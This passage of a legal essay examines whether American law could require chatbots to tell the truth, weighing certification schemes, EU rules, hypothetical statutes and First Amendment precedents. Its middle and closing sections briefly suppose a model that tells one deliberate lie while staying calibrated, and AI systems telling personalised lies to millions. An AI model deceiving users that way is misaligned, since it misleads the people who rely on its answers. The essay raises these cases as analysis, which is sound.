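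Certification is difficult. If a model produces a negligent falsehood in one of every 1,000 answers, a test of 1,000 random questions would find none about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A certifier would therefore need many thousands of questions and an automated grader. A developer could also submit one model for testing and release another, so Evans and colleagues suggest audits with severe penalties.

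They also explain why an evaluator can't rely on calibration alone. A model could make ten statements and give each a 90% chance of being true, when nine are obviously true and one is a deliberate lie. It would be perfectly calibrated but would still mislead the user about the statement that mattered. To catch the lie, a regulator would have to judge individual answers, which calibration seemed to make unnecessary.

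The paper itself warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, an official method of deciding what is true could stop people from correcting its mistakes. Evans and colleagues would therefore target only "egregious untruths", let systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators too closely to their earlier decisions. An adjudicator that deferred to the CDC on vaccines and autism would have reversed its rulings when the agency rewrote its page on the subject.

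Their design also conflicts with American law. They rejected a standard based on harm because tracing the harm from a false statement is slow and expensive. But the courts in *Alvarez* and *Kohls* looked for harm. If a statute dropped that requirement to make enforcement practical, it would no longer resemble defamation and fraud law.

### Careless speech

Three Oxford researchers proposed a different duty after ChatGPT's release. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", their term for subtle errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers delivered with confidence. They searched European Union law for a duty to tell the truth and found only limited ones, for sectors such as science and education. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they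 are talking to a chatbot, but imposes no general duty to make the chatbot's answers true.

They would require developers to align their models with a wide and representative range of reliable sources and to report publicly on how they do it. On contentious topics, developers would have to consult the people affected. The authors insist that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth.

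Part of their technical case is out of date. They wrote that models rarely signal how confident they are and always try to answer, but by late 2026 some leading models declined to answer most of the questions they would have got wrong. Their concern about subtle errors still applies, because a model that doesn't guess can oversimplify.

An American court would have two objections to the duty Wachter and colleagues propose. They describe the harm of careless speech as intangible, long-term and cumulative, which makes it hard to prove under strict scrutiny. And the requirement to represent a plurality of sources resembles the Texas law in *Moody*, which tried to give social media users a better balance of views. Variety and accuracy conflict on whether vaccines cause autism, and an official would have to decide how much space the weaker claim deserved.

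Europe already has one accuracy rule that applies to chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb used this rule to file a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's regulator, because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of two of his own children. In neither case did noyb have to prove financial loss or that OpenAI knew of the error beforehand, as it might in an American defamation suit. But the rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it does not apply to a false claim about vaccines. European courts can also weigh free expression against other rights without applying a test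 as demanding as strict scrutiny.

Later writing has mostly questioned whether a new duty would work or is needed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement with a reference dataset is not the same as truth, which also requires justification and context, so a law that raised accuracy scores could hide the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that ordinary defamation law can already deal with false and disparaging statements by language models. This would help a developer show that a less restrictive remedy exists, but only for falsehoods about people.

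### A minimum test score

Suppose Congress barred developers from offering a chatbot to the public unless it answered at least 70% of 1,000 factual questions correctly. Strict scrutiny would apply only if a chatbot's answers are speech, so assume they are.

The government would argue that the statute is a product standard, like a crash test, and favours no subject or viewpoint. A court might agree and apply less strict scrutiny. But under the First Circuit's reasoning in the Puerto Rico case, a rule is content-based if applying it requires an official to judge whether statements are true. The statute would also stop a developer from releasing a model until it had passed, and courts are especially suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken.

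Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to identify an interest more specific than "accurate information." In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state couldn't show that the games directly caused harm. Congress would need similar proof that wrong answers cause harm, but most wrong answers on a general knowledge test hurt no one.

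The statute would also fit its purpose badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern drug doses. A model that got all of those wrong but answered 750 of the rest correctly would pass with 75%. A model built for pharmacists that got every dose right, but only 500 of the other questions, would fail with 60%.

Requiring models to reach a minimum accuracy score could even increase hallucination. A model that guesses when unsure can outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains, as on an ordinary leaderboard, so the statute could allow the guessing model and ban the other. Congress could cap the error rate instead, but then a model that refused every question would pass.

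The statute would almost certainly fail, because publishing the scores would be a less restrictive way to help users choose. The choice of threshold would also be hard to defend. A minimum score of 80% on Artificial Analysis's benchmark would have excluded every leading model in late 2026.

### A list of approved answers

A second statute might require every chatbot to give state-approved answers to a list of questions about vaccines and elections. That would be both viewpoint discrimination and compelled speech, so there is no argument for a less strict standard of review.

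The state, like California, would have a compelling interest. But it could try to protect public health and elections by publishing its own answers and letting developers decide whether to use them. Having mostly correct answers on the list would not help the state either. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. A list of approved medical answers from that year would have required everyone to repeat that mistake.

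One part of the list could survive if the state rewrote it as a ban on giving voters a false date, place or method of voting. Such a ban would not favor any side in a political argument. Mendez named these facts as a possible subject for a narrower law, and in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) the Supreme Court remarked that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Claims about these facts can be checked against a published schedule that officials set before the election, and counter-speech comes too late for a voter who learns the truth after the polls close.

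Nobody intends a hallucinated date to mislead, though, so the ban would need some requirement of fault. It could apply only when a developer knew that its model was giving a wrong date and did nothing. It should also let a model decline to answer and link to the election office. With those limits, the developer would never have to state anything, and the law would affect few true answers. The rewritten ban would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. It would have to exclude the question "Was the 2020 election stolen?", even though courts and officials have answered it, because the answer is part of a political dispute.

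### A duty for medical and legal advice

A third statute might hold chatbots that give medical or legal advice to the standard of a competent doctor or lawyer. Its defenders would say that government has always regulated the professions, including what professionals tell their clients.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in *Chiles*. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor whose therapy is only talking. Colorado described its ban on conversion therapy as a rule about treatment, and the lower courts agreed that it regulated professional conduct. Gorsuch replied that "the First Amendment is no word game" and recognised no separate category of professional speech with weaker protection.

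He did accept two situations in which professionals get less protection. The government may require them to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and it may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. For example, a surgeon must explain the risks of an operation because operating without consent would be an assault. When a chatbot only answers questions, its developer can argue that there is no such conduct and that the state is regulating speech alone, as Colorado was.

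Licensing doesn't solve the problem either. According to the majority, licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and a state's power over qualifications does not let it dictate a point of view. So a regulator that fined a developer whenever its chatbot departed from the medical consensus would probably lose in court, because it would be punishing an answer that injured no one and perhaps accurately explained a minority opinion.

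Malpractice suits offer a better model. Gorsuch distinguished them from Colorado's law because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and strict requirements of proof leave room for protected speech. A legislature could write the same requirements into a duty for chatbot developers. Suppose a drug's label gives a maximum dose of 500 milligrams, a chatbot tells a patient 5,000, and the patient is hospitalized. The patient would have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking doses against the label, and that the wrong answer led to the overdose. On legal questions, the duty could cover a tenant's deadline for responding to an eviction suit, which a statute sets, but not a prediction of who will win.

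Developers would answer that malpractice law has never applied to publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But every reader of a book gets the same text, whereas a chatbot that tailors its answer to a patient's weight, symptoms and other medicines is giving personal advice. Justice Byron White argued in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that government has more power over advice to a particular client than over publications for the public.

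A narrow duty might also benefit from Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, which Justice Sotomayor joined. Kagan thinks that rules on medical speech may deserve a milder test if they are viewpoint-neutral and there is no realistic possibility that government is suppressing ideas. A duty to check doses against labels fits that description, but a duty to give "accurate" advice about vaccines does not, because someone would have to choose between the pediatricians and the CDC. Justice Jackson, who dissented alone, would give states even more freedom, but she relied on their long-standing power over licensed professionals, and chatbots are not licensed.

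Critics think *Chiles* has damaged the regulation of human professionals too. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that it greatly reduces the power of government and the professions to limit what practitioners say. The Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* complains that the Court overlooked the many existing rules on professional speech that protect patients and clients. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the decision to affect other laws on medical practice. The critics have good reason to worry that the decision will weaken discipline by licensing boards, which may not require an injured patient, but less reason to worry about lawsuits by people who were hurt, because the majority took care to distinguish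 those.

If a court did apply strict scrutiny to the narrow duty, the government would have a much better case for it than for a general test score. Preventing overdoses is a compelling interest, and a wrong dose can directly injure a patient. Developers would argue that a warning is less restrictive, but the government could show that patients who had seen warnings still relied on wrong answers.

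### The case for stricter rules on machines

Supporters of a broader duty think courts should not protect a machine's errors the way they protect a person's. They can point first to how much people rely on chatbots. Wachter and colleagues note that companies promote chatbots as knowledgeable assistants but put warnings in easily missed notices, and that people tend to take fluent language as a sign of understanding. This reliance is a good reason to compensate someone harmed by trusting a wrong answer, but a weaker reason to let government choose the answer, since users would rely just as heavily on the government's mistakes.

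Evans and colleagues raise a more distinctive concern, that one AI system could tell personalised lies to millions of people, which no human liar could do. But a legal standard would also operate at scale, because it would apply to every system at once. Suppose several chatbots each have a 5% chance of being wrong about some fact, and their errors are unrelated. A user who asks two of them has only a 0.25% chance of getting two wrong answers. If every chatbot must follow one official answer key that is wrong 5% of the time, asking a second chatbot doesn't help. Real models share much of their training text, so their errors overlap and asking twice helps less than this, but a single key would remove the benefit entirely.

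Supporters can also argue that an accuracy rule doesn't burden anyone's conscience. Alvarez faced prison for his own words, whereas no one has to profess a belief when a developer is required to correct a model. Evans and colleagues also suggest that people may care less about a machine's right to lie than a person's. This argument weakens the comparison with schoolchildren forced to salute a flag.

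However, the First Amendment protects more than conscience. Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply, whatever its owners believed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting model output, though, like Atkinson and colleagues, it treats intention as essential. If a state required chatbots to say that studies have "not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism, no employee would have to believe it, but a parent who asked would get a worse answer. By contrast, a patient loses nothing when a developer corrects a model's answer that gives a dose contradicting the drug's label.
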